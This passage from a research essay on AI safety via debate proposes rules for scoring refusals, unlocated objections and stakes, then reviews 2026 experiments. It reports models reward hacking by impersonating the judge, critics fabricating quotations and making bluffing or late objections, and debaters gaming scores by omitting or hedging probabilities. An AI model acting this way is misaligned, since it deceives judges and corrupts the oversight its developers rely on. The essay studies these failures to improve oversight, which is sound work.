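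The strict rule rewards teams for making as many arguments as possible. In American policy debate, many speakers read at about 300 words per minute, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). In the high school format, one speaker has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of opposing speeches. At that speed, the speaker has 1,500 words to answer 3,900, so the opposing team can use weak arguments much as the dishonest debater used distractions in Kovařík and Carey's model.

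AI debate doesn't need this rule. A debater can ignore its opponent's other points without conceding them, but in the game Irving and colleagues describe, it can't abandon the line of dispute it is on. In their holiday example, Alice suggests Alaska and her opponent answers with Bali. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater resigns when it thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

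The judge should therefore consider which argument the debater has left unanswered. The judge learns little when a debater doesn't point out a flaw in its opponent's obfuscated argument, because the debater probably couldn't have found one. The judge learns much more when a debater doesn't answer an attack on its own argument, because a debater should be able to defend a case that it chose and built.

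A rule from policy debate would make refusals harder to abuse. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in the final speeches, so a team can't withhold an objection until nobody can reply. Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, suggests a similar rule in a comment on the same post. Debaters would have to make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to something new. A debater that refused to engage early on could not then point out, at the end, a flaw that had been there from the start.

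### What a refusing debater should have to say

An honest debater can explain why it declines to engage with an argument without knowing where the flaw is. The information the judge can ask for depends on how the debater declines.

| Refusal | When it is honest | What the debater should have to say |
|---|---|---|
| Resting its case | It has better grounds for rejecting the conclusion than the opponent's argument gives for accepting it | Its probability for the conclusion, its grounds, and what evidence would change its mind |
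| Declining to pick a branch | It thinks the flaw is about equally likely to be in any branch | A probability for each branch |
| Asking for the full text | The argument is short enough to write, and the debater could check it | What it counts as one step, and how long it needs to read the text |
| Saying that it can't tell | It really is uncertain about the point it names | Whether it is unsure which step fails or whether the conclusion is true |

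A debater that rests its case must state its grounds, which limits what it can gain by resting. To use Moore's reversal, it still needs evidence against the conclusion, and a short rival argument is far more useful to the judge than an intuition.

A debater that declines to pick a branch should ask for a random choice instead of leaving the choice to its opponent. In the 64-leaf example, a random path has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the false leaf, the same as the honest debater's own guess. If the opponent chooses the path and knows where the false leaf is, the chance is zero. A debater that thinks one branch is 90% likely to contain the flaw has no honest reason to decline. Barnes and Christiano deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing a branch, and end the debate if neither debater accepts the deduction, so under their rules a debater may also decline simply because it doesn't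 expect to gain enough from choosing.

A debater may also claim not to know an answer that it does know. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the answer is 1 if an odd number of coins landed heads and 0 if an even number did. Suppose there are 11 fair coins, and both debaters know how every coin landed but can reveal only ten each. The debater that the truth would hurt won't reveal the coin that the other has to leave out. The judge's estimate stays at 50%, because one unseen coin is enough to reverse the answer. Each debater does best by answering 50%, since the model rewards answers that are close to the judge's final estimate.

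## Scoring these moves without rewarding evasion

Trained debaters do whatever the scoring rewards. In the coin example, that means answering 50% however the coins landed. If a rule gives credit for an objection, critics will learn to make it whether or not they believe it.

Suppose a judge hears 100 debates, each about an argument too long to check during the debate. Fifty of the arguments are sound, and fifty each contain one false leaf that nobody can find. In all 100 debates, the critic makes an unlocated objection. Critics of the flawed arguments do so because they have good evidence against the conclusion, while critics of the sound ones do so because it might win them the debate.

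The judge hears the objection whether or not the argument is flawed, so the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the judge's probability that the argument is flawed stays at 50%. A judge who always credits the objection rejects all 100 arguments, and one who always ignores it accepts all 100. Either judge makes 50 mistakes, about as many as a judge who tosses a coin in each debate.

The objection is useful only if critics make it more often about flawed arguments than about sound ones. If they made it about 95% of the flawed arguments and 5% of the sound ones, the ratio would be 19, and a judge who trusted it would make about five mistakes instead of 50. Critics could do this without knowing where any flaw was, as long as they had a reason to keep quiet when they didn't believe there was one.

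### Turning the objection into a bet

A stake can give critics that reason. After a critic objects, a random draw decides whether someone checks the whole argument, leaf by leaf. If the check finds a flaw, the critic gains 1. If it doesn't, the critic loses s. Keeping quiet scores 0. A critic that thinks the chance of a flaw is p expects this from each objection that someone checks:

p − (1 − p)s

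The result is positive only if p is above s/(1 + s). With s = 4, the chance of a flaw must be above 80%. The honest critic in the 64-leaf example is 95% sure there is a flaw, so it expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 by objecting. A critic that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.5, and one that knows the argument is sound expects to lose 4, so both keep quiet. A stake of 1 would set the threshold at 50%, and a stake of 19 would set it at 95%.

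If the critics' private evidence is right 95% of the time, this produces the ratio of 19. Their silence is informative too, because 95% of the arguments they leave alone are sound. These include true arguments that depend on every leaf, and a limit on sensitivity may exclude such arguments.

Checking all 64 leaves in one debate out of 100 adds little work, less than one leaf per debate on average. For an argument with a million leaves, checking at the same rate would add an average of 10,000 leaves per debate.

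*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and older versions of the American SAT as exams that use the same arithmetic, and proposes it for tests of language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold t. If t is 80%, the penalty is 4 points. Without a penalty, guessing always has a better expected score than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten benchmarks that the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a model may tend to guess even before anyone trains it to debate.

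### Where the bet breaks down

The stake is only an illustration, and it fails if unchecked objections still help the critic win. Suppose a share c of debates get a full check, and an objection that nobody checks gains the critic w compared with keeping quiet. Its expected gain from objecting is then:

c × (p − (1 − p)s) + (1 − c) × w

With c = 1%, w = 1 and s = 4, a critic that knows the argument is sound still expects to gain 0.95 by objecting, so it will object every time. The likelihood ratio then returns to 1. To keep the threshold at 80%, the designer would have to raise the stake.

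| Share of debates checked in full | Stake needed if an unchecked objection gains 1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 49 |
| 1% | 499 |

A penalty of 499 is a poor training signal because it is rarely applied. An honest critic that objects at 95% confidence would receive it about once in 2,000 debates, and a dishonest one might go 100 debates without receiving it.

A simpler rule is to give the critic no reward for an unlocated objection that nobody checks. The judge can still use the objection when deciding whether to trust the answer. The critic then learns only from checked debates, but it doesn't need many. After 100 checks, the honest critic's average gain of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.11.

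The judge also has to check every leaf. If the judge checks only 16 of the 64, the honest critic's objection succeeds just 24% of the time, and at s = 4 the critic expects to lose about 2.8. Lowering the stake to 0.25 would restore the 80% threshold, but only if the designer knew that flawed arguments contain a single false leaf. If they contained four, critics would benefit from objecting at 29% confidence.

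Judges' mistakes also lower the threshold. If the judge wrongly marks one true leaf in 100 as false, a full check will wrongly report a flaw in 47% of sound 64-leaf arguments. With a stake of 4, this lowers the threshold from 80% to 62%. Checking every leaf marked false a second time would remove most of these errors.

The hardest problem is that people can check a 64-leaf argument in full but not one with a million leaves, and a critic can easily tell the two apart. It might learn to be honest about short arguments and bluff about long ones. The designer can partly prevent this by including long arguments whose conclusions people have already settled another way, and having the critic bet on the conclusion instead of the steps. For other long arguments, the designer has to hope that habits learned on checkable arguments carry over.

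### Models that ignore the stated stake

Models don't necessarily act on an announced stake. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on trivia questions. The prompt stated how confident a model had to be before answering. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined at a 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, the share fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%, though it should have risen.

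The models hardly used the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a test in which four leading models declined more questions as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by declining everything. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. According to Moon, the models declined about equally often whatever the penalty.

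These tests only described the penalty in a prompt. Critics trained with the penalty as part of their reward may learn to respond to it, but the evidence from training is mixed. When Moon trained one model to follow stated thresholds, it didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training. Moon also cites work in which a model trained on many penalties responded weakly to them, while models trained on one penalty each did better. This suggests using a single penalty throughout training.

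The alternative is to ask the critic for a probability and let the rules apply the threshold. A higher threshold then always means fewer objections. But the probabilities have to be accurate on the questions under debate. Moon corrected the models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied the correction to another set, and at the 75% threshold this did worse than telling the models they could abstain.

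A low rate of unlocated objections therefore doesn't show that the stake is working, because the critics may just have learned to say less. If they are responding to the stake, they will object less often when it goes up, and they will drop the objections they are least sure of.

### Charges for pursuing a branch

A critic that can name the false step doesn't need to bet, because the judge can settle its objection immediately. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) find that when one debater has written out a whole calculation and the other points to a wrong step, the judge needs to read only the step's location, its claimed result and its two inputs. These come to 23 bits for a calculation with about a million steps. They assume the debaters have unlimited ability, so the critic always finds the wrong step.

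Real debaters have to search for the flaw, and the rules must specify who chooses the next branch. If a coin toss decides, a dishonest debater can loop by repeating the same question whenever it wins. Suppose each repetition sends the debate back to the top of a six-level argument. The honest debater then has to win six tosses in a row to reach a leaf, which takes 126 rounds on average. With 20 levels, it takes about two million.

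To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano introduced their score deduction for choosing a branch. If both debaters are willing to take the deduction, a random draw decides which one chooses, and if neither is, the debate ends. With a deduction of 0.02, a debater that kept looping in the six-level example would lose about 1.26 on average before its opponent reached a leaf, which is more than a win would add if winning earns 1. The honest debater would lose just as much while the looping went on, but only 0.12 once it stopped.

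The same charge also deters an honest critic that doesn't know where the flaw is. In the 64-leaf argument, choosing branches at random gives it a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the false leaf. If finding that leaf earns 1, six charges are worthwhile only if each is below about 0.0026. A critic that knew the way would accept charges of up to about 0.17. Any charge between those figures usefully separates critics that know where the flaw is from those that don't. But when the argument is obfuscated, neither side has a reason to accept such a charge, so the debate ends early with nothing resolved. A charge low enough to keep the honest critic searching doesn't help much, because the search nearly always ends at a true leaf.

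### Conceding objections and having the last word

In the 2019 trials, a debater could cede an objection, which then became part of its argument, or challenge it and let the whole debate depend on it. If the debaters ceded every objection, the judge had to assume under the rules that each would probably have held up.

Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to make any objection that is more than 10% likely to succeed. An honest debater should challenge an objection only if that gives it a better chance of winning than ceding would. If it would still have a 90% chance of winning after ceding, it should cede even an objection that it is 85% sure of defeating. The judge would then treat a bad objection as probably good.

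Writing a better instruction is hard because what an objection means depends on when debaters make it, which depends on how the judge will interpret it. A stake avoids this circularity because the critic's reward depends on the result of a full check rather than on the judge's interpretation.

Part of the problem is that a debater rewarded only for winning has nothing to lose by trying a long shot once it is behind. If it is rewarded for expected score instead, each further false claim reduces its reward. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* goes further and scores every statement. If the judge thinks a statement defeats the previous one, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater that concedes loses no more points.

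The loss is larger than the gain because any statement may be the last. Suppose the debate stops with probability e after each statement, and a debater answers a good criticism with a bad one. If the loss for a defeat were 1 point, the debater would gain 1 point now and lose it only if the debate continued, for an average gain of e. With a loss of 2 points, the debater's average gain is 1 − 2(1 − e), which is negative whenever e is below 50%.

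But under this scoring, one debater's gain no longer equals the other's loss, and Vojtěch Kovařík had argued against such changes. In his example, which the essay quotes, a debater sees a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keeps quiet if it means both sides lose.

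*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* acknowledges that this matters for its own proposal. A debater that doesn't trust its opponent does best to resign early and avoid further losses. Honest debaters also concede at once, so training produces few examples of the later exchanges in which debaters refute dishonest objections. A later note says the essay gives little reason to prefer its scoring to the usual kind. The essay also assumes that someone can always explain what is wrong with a bad argument, but neither debater can do this for an obfuscated argument. Lechner and colleagues still think training debaters to cooperate is a promising and neglected idea.

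Kovařík's example still allows a stake, but it limits what the designer should penalise. A critic should risk losing points for claiming there is an error somewhere, but never just for confusing the judge. If naming a false step still earns full credit, a critic that has found one has an incentive to name it even if it is hard to explain.

The rules also have to cover debaters that leave out what the judge asked for. When Guan and Hou measured the accuracy of an estimator's probabilities before any training, a few debates appeared to have a perfect score of zero because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability and there was nothing to score. This made the average look better than it should have. A model trained on such a score could learn to omit its probabilities. Giving a missing probability the worst possible score removes that incentive.

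### What to do when nothing is resolved

Some debates will end before anyone has found a flaw or fully checked the argument, so the rules need a default verdict. In the 2019 trials, the judge accepted any argument in which the opponent couldn't show a flaw. Prover-estimator debate rejects arguments that are too fragile for its rules, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring "on the side of safety".

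Rejecting by default protects soundness at the expense of true but fragile arguments, and accepting by default does the reverse.

Rejecting an argument doesn't have to mean accepting the opposite conclusion. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument is too fragile. But if a judge has to name a winner, rejecting the argument for one answer means the other side wins, even if it has offered no argument.

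The rules should therefore let the judge call a debate unresolved, and neither side should gain from that result. If it counted as half a win, a debater with a false answer could aim for it by stalling and causing confusion, a tactic Barnes and colleagues worried about.

The default can also vary within one debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work well if every important question divided neatly into those two types, which they call an optimistic hope.

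The designer can choose between accepting and rejecting by comparing the harm each mistake would do. If acting on a false conclusion does harm A and failing to act on a true one does harm R, the judge should accept only when the conclusion's probability is above A/(A + R). A judge who started undecided, then checked 48 of the 64 leaves and found them all true, should give the conclusion a probability of 80%. If acting on a false conclusion is three times as harmful as failing to act on a true one, the threshold is 75% and the judge should accept. If it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90% and the judge should reject.

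### When each mistake costs more

In training, people usually don't act on the answers, so the main harm of a wrong verdict is what it teaches the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to average out and worry only about systematic ones. Accepting obfuscated arguments is a systematic mistake. A prover that can build them on demand gets a reward each time, so it learns to build more.

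Rejecting true but fragile arguments is also a systematic error, but it does less harm if the prover has another way to argue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a prover needs only one stable argument for its answer, and that losing with fragile arguments trains it to use the stable one. If no stable argument exists, the prover learns that the true answer gets no reward. Rejecting is therefore usually the less harmful mistake in training, as long as giving no answer scores better than giving a false one.

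Developers can also tell when the rules reject too many arguments. In prover-estimator debate, the prover's average payoff falls below a known level if its arguments are too fragile or it can't answer its own subclaims. The critic also affects what the prover learns from rejections. A critic that wins every unresolved debate will learn to raise vague doubts about everything. Prover-estimator debate discourages this with the prover's consistency reward, and other protocols need something like a stake for the critic.

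Once the system is in use, the harm from a wrong verdict depends on what people do with it. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an isolated data centre and sends back something like a scientific paper. They call a setting low-stakes if a few bad decisions can cause only a little damage. In such a setting, the company can tolerate some wrong verdicts and keep training the agent as it works. An agent that goes wrong in 1% of 1,000 actions makes about ten errors, which is acceptable if serious sabotage would take far more than ten.

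Buhl and colleagues propose a stricter rule for the finished paper, which the company would use only if a checker model found it true in every one of several debates. Suppose each debate passes 20% of false papers and 90% of true ones. If errors are independent across debates, requiring a paper to pass all three of three debates lets through 0.8% of false papers and 73% of true ones. Repetition helps much less against an obfuscated flaw, because all three debates would probably fail to expose it.

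Outside low-stakes settings, one wrong acceptance may be enough to cause a disaster, so an unresolved argument for going ahead should fail. But rejecting every unresolved argument would be unsafe. If the argument is that new software contains a back door, wrongly rejecting it is the dangerous mistake, while wrongly accepting it may only cause a delay. The designer should attach the default to an action, such as not installing the software until someone resolves the question, so that a dishonest debater can't reverse the default by rephrasing the claim.

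### Rules for each move

The table sets out how a judge could score each move by a debater that can't name a false step.

| Move | What the debater must state | What the judge can check | What earns credit | What signals evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an unlocated objection | How likely a flaw is, and that it accepts the stake | The whole argument, in debates drawn at random after the objection | A flaw found in a full check | Objecting equally often whatever the stake |
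| Citing evidence against the conclusion | Its probability for the conclusion, and the source of its confidence | A short rival argument, or the debater's record on settled questions | A rival argument that survives a complete check | Confidence that stays the same after many clean checks, or a rival argument too long to check |
| Objecting to length or fragility | An error rate per step, and which errors would overturn the conclusion | The argument's sensitivity, and the error rate in a random sample of steps | Sensitivity above the agreed limit, or a sample that confirms the error rate | A complaint that would apply equally to a computer-checked proof |
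| Putting probabilities on subclaims | A conditional probability for each subclaim, and one for the conclusion | Whether the figures fit together, and how they score on questions with known answers | A good average under a proper scoring rule | Missing figures, or the same doubt about every conclusion it attacks |
| Making the opponent find a wrong estimate | A probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims | Whether estimates agree from round to round, and the answer at the final leaf | Estimates in which the opponent can't predict the errors | Doubt about a claim that disappears when the opponent breaks the claim down |
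| Testing whether a flaw could have been found | What type of flaw it suspects, and how often it finds flaws of that type | How many planted errors each debater finds | Evidence that the opponent's side misses errors of that type | Missing planted errors that a copy with no side to defend can find |
| Declining to engage | What it is declining to do, why, and what would make it engage | Whether it engages once the opponent meets that condition | Accurate probabilities and grounds, with nothing for the refusal itself | New demands after the opponent meets the first one, or a late objection to something visible from the start |

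## What happens when models are trained and judged in debates

Scoring rules for these moves work only if debaters learn to respond to them. In 2026, several teams trained models through debate or measured how well people and weaker models judge debates. None of their experiments included arguments built to hide a flaw from the critic, so the results test the honest debater's moves only indirectly. But they show what critics learn when a judge's verdict is their reward, and what judges do with objections they can't easily check.

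### Training on prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct, and the prover broke that claim into subclaims. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the judge, checking each leaf (a subclaim that isn't broken down further) several times and taking the majority answer. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, so the judge was much stronger than they were.

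The two debaters, an estimator and a prover, had different rewards. The estimator's reward depended only on its Brier score, measured against the judge's answers. The prover received a higher reward for picking subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for breakdowns that led to the correct option. The prover learned through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth iteration, so that the estimator could keep up.

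These rewards leave out part of the protocol. The estimator rated each subclaim separately instead of giving a joint distribution. Guan and Hou also describe no consistency reward, so the estimator could contradict its earlier estimates without penalty.

Neither debater learned much. The estimator avoided some of its worst Brier scores early in training, but its score kept fluctuating and its accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate after training a larger, three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could see the passage. An honest estimator should spread its doubt when it can't locate a flaw, but this one seems to have done so because it couldn't answer the questions.

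The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's, was almost flat, and Guan and Hou think an untrained prover would have done about as well. The prover's breakdowns often made little sense. In the sample debate, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the leaf had no direct connection to the first subclaim. The judge can rate such a leaf correctly and still learn nothing about the answer. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better after 120 iterations, which took four days.

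Guan and Hou trace the failure to incoherent breakdowns, which make the judge's answers at the leaves noisy. Noisy answers make it hard for the estimator to become calibrated, and a badly calibrated estimator gives the prover little to learn from. They call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale". Ordinary training didn't find honesty, even though it may be the best strategy in theory.

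The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The smallest prover was updated only every fifth iteration, for at most 100 iterations, and a penalty discouraged it from changing, so it is unsurprising that it barely changed in 20 or fewer updates. According to the paper's abstract, the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, but a prover that hardly changed can't have learned to exploit anything. The paper reports baseline figures only for an untrained prover and estimator, although the design also included a single model answering directly and an ordinary debate between two models. Without figures for those baselines, we can't tell whether the protocol failed or whether models this small would have failed to learn from any reward in this set-up.

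Guan and Hou say that they built no benchmark with hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation. They also kept the trees shallow to save computing power, which excluded the long chains of dependent subclaims where obfuscation arises. Their study therefore doesn't show whether an estimator can defend itself against an obfuscated argument, though it shows how much has to work before anyone can test this. They propose first getting reliable answers at the leaves, then collecting coherent breakdowns, training the estimator alone until it is calibrated, training both debaters together, and finally testing with hidden flaws.

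### Training against a weaker judge on mathematics

Training went better in a simpler game at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. One copy, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

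In the baseline, only Alice and the judge took part. Alice soon learned reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting the judge's errors instead of solving the problem. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its votes became less correlated with whether her answers were right.

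Debate largely prevented this. The judge's votes kept tracking the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of a 4.7-point gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

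Bob became a less honest critic over the same period. Early on he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He sometimes pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped and sometimes quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A prompt telling him to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that he used bold type and capitals to insist that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". A judge should expect objections like these from any critic that faces no penalty for making them.

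Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't very troubled by Bob's lies. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they compare Bob to a motivated defence lawyer. They worry more that he can hack the judge. In early runs without a length limit, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also stop him from explaining a subtle flaw. It also leaves little room for a rival derivation, which Bob often needs because the judge rules on the final answer, and a bad step in Alice's reasoning doesn't prove that her answer is wrong.

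In a side experiment closer to the honest debater's problem, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, using the correct answers. He learned to classify each solution accurately as right or wrong when that was his only task, but he improved slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its feedback was noisy. A critic can therefore correctly classify a solution as wrong and still lose. The experiment didn't measure whether Bob could name the wrong step, so it doesn't show how often he lost because he couldn't find the flaw.

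The team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. In preliminary runs, neither allowing draws nor using a critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice did better than the baseline. The result for draws is a reason to doubt any rule that lets a judge leave a debate unresolved, although the paper gives few details of those runs.

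None of the problems was designed to hide its flaws, and a capable critic can usually check a competition answer by solving the problem again. The study therefore shows that debate can protect a weak judge from crude tricks and ordinary mistakes, but not what would happen if Alice learned to write solutions whose errors Bob couldn't detect.

An experiment from July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, turned out worse for the judge. It trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, an easier set of problems, with its reasoning limited to 768 tokens. The baselines were again a solver alone with the judge and a solver trained on correct answers. The solver's accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution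 in the first and attack it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. A ban on new arguments in final speeches would rule out that tactic. The model had nearly mastered the problems before training, so this experiment provides even less evidence about flaws that are hard to find.

### Adding rounds without training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, imitated their effect by sampling. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes more than 52,000 model calls and costs about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. Choosing the solution that the judge scores highest out of several gives a rough idea of what a solver would learn from that judge, and choosing the most damaging critiques gives a rough idea of what a critic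 would learn.

The study covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming questions, picking solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. But on the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

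Choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. That seems to conflict with two other results. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob had to train alongside Alice, and *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) reports that critics trained together with a text or code generator work better than fixed critics. The null result may be due to the small number of questions or the limited amount of selection, and Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim it is conclusive.

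The critics in this study had no private space to reason, so they often began to object before they knew what was wrong. They named several supposed flaws, took them back, and sometimes then found a real one, but by then the judge no longer trusted them. This isn't obfuscation, because the critic could find the flaw, but it suggests that an honest debater should search privately and, if the search fails, give a probability instead of guessing at one step after another.

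### What weak judges do with a critic

The critics in these experiments had a reason to attack every solution. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that reason. Their critic could agree or disagree with a solution, and they didn't train any of the models. They used pairs of models from the same family, in which the stronger model played both debaters and the weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. In the main baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

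The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores, which average their performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that accepted everything could be right 61% of the time on one set of solutions but score only 0.38. The last column is for judges that saw the solution but no argument.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
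| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

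Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as improvements over consultancy. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with the solution alone, so debate only undid the harm caused by one-sided argument. In the other four, the judge did better with debate than with either consultancy or the solution alone.

Elasky and colleagues' preprint *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains the difference: debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. On code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those with one.

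Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The cases that fooled the critic were probably harder, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably often accepting the critic's view without checking it. When critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a wrong solution. An obfuscated argument could therefore mislead the judge if the critic treated its own failure to find a flaw as a reason to agree.

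Rebuttals added almost nothing here, although they helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. This is probably because these critics gained nothing by bluffing, so the proposer had few false objections to answer. A commenter on the June post objected that the set-up was closer to a grader with some extra help than to adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

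The preprint is too quick to say that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply because the theory assumes a different debate structure and particular gaps in computing power. Barnes and Christiano described people building such arguments in ordinary language, and a critic can miss a bug in a wrong program under any protocol. The experiment planted no such bugs. It also scored critics on whether they took the right side, not on whether they named the faulty step, so a critic that took the right side without finding the flaw would have received full credit.

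### People and models as judges

An honest debater that cites evidence against a conclusion needs a judge who can give up a prior belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about little-known facts in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words.

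People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In the consultancy baseline, where a single model argued for one assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it finished nine points higher. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

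After debates, accuracy rose for some model judges and fell for others. When prompts didn't tell the models what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When prompts gave the models a false belief about the topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

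Most of these models knew far more of the answers to begin with than the people did, although the paper's title makes people sound like the better judges. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the people were. The people improved more, but a false belief that comes from a prompt may not behave like one that a person really holds. A well-informed opponent could contradict the false statements directly, so the study bears on how judges weigh conflicting evidence, but not on what they do when nobody can say which step is wrong.

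Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the reader. Compared with unaltered debates, these tactics shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the side was right or wrong. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect by itself.

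Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left its opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to the tactics. They kept only versions that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of selected, unanswered manipulation, and a live opponent might reduce it. Some arguments contained deliberate fallacies of familiar types, such as straw men and false dilemmas, which a critic could have named. If such flaws can sway readers, careful arguments with no visible flaw could be even harder to resist.

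### How high to set the standard

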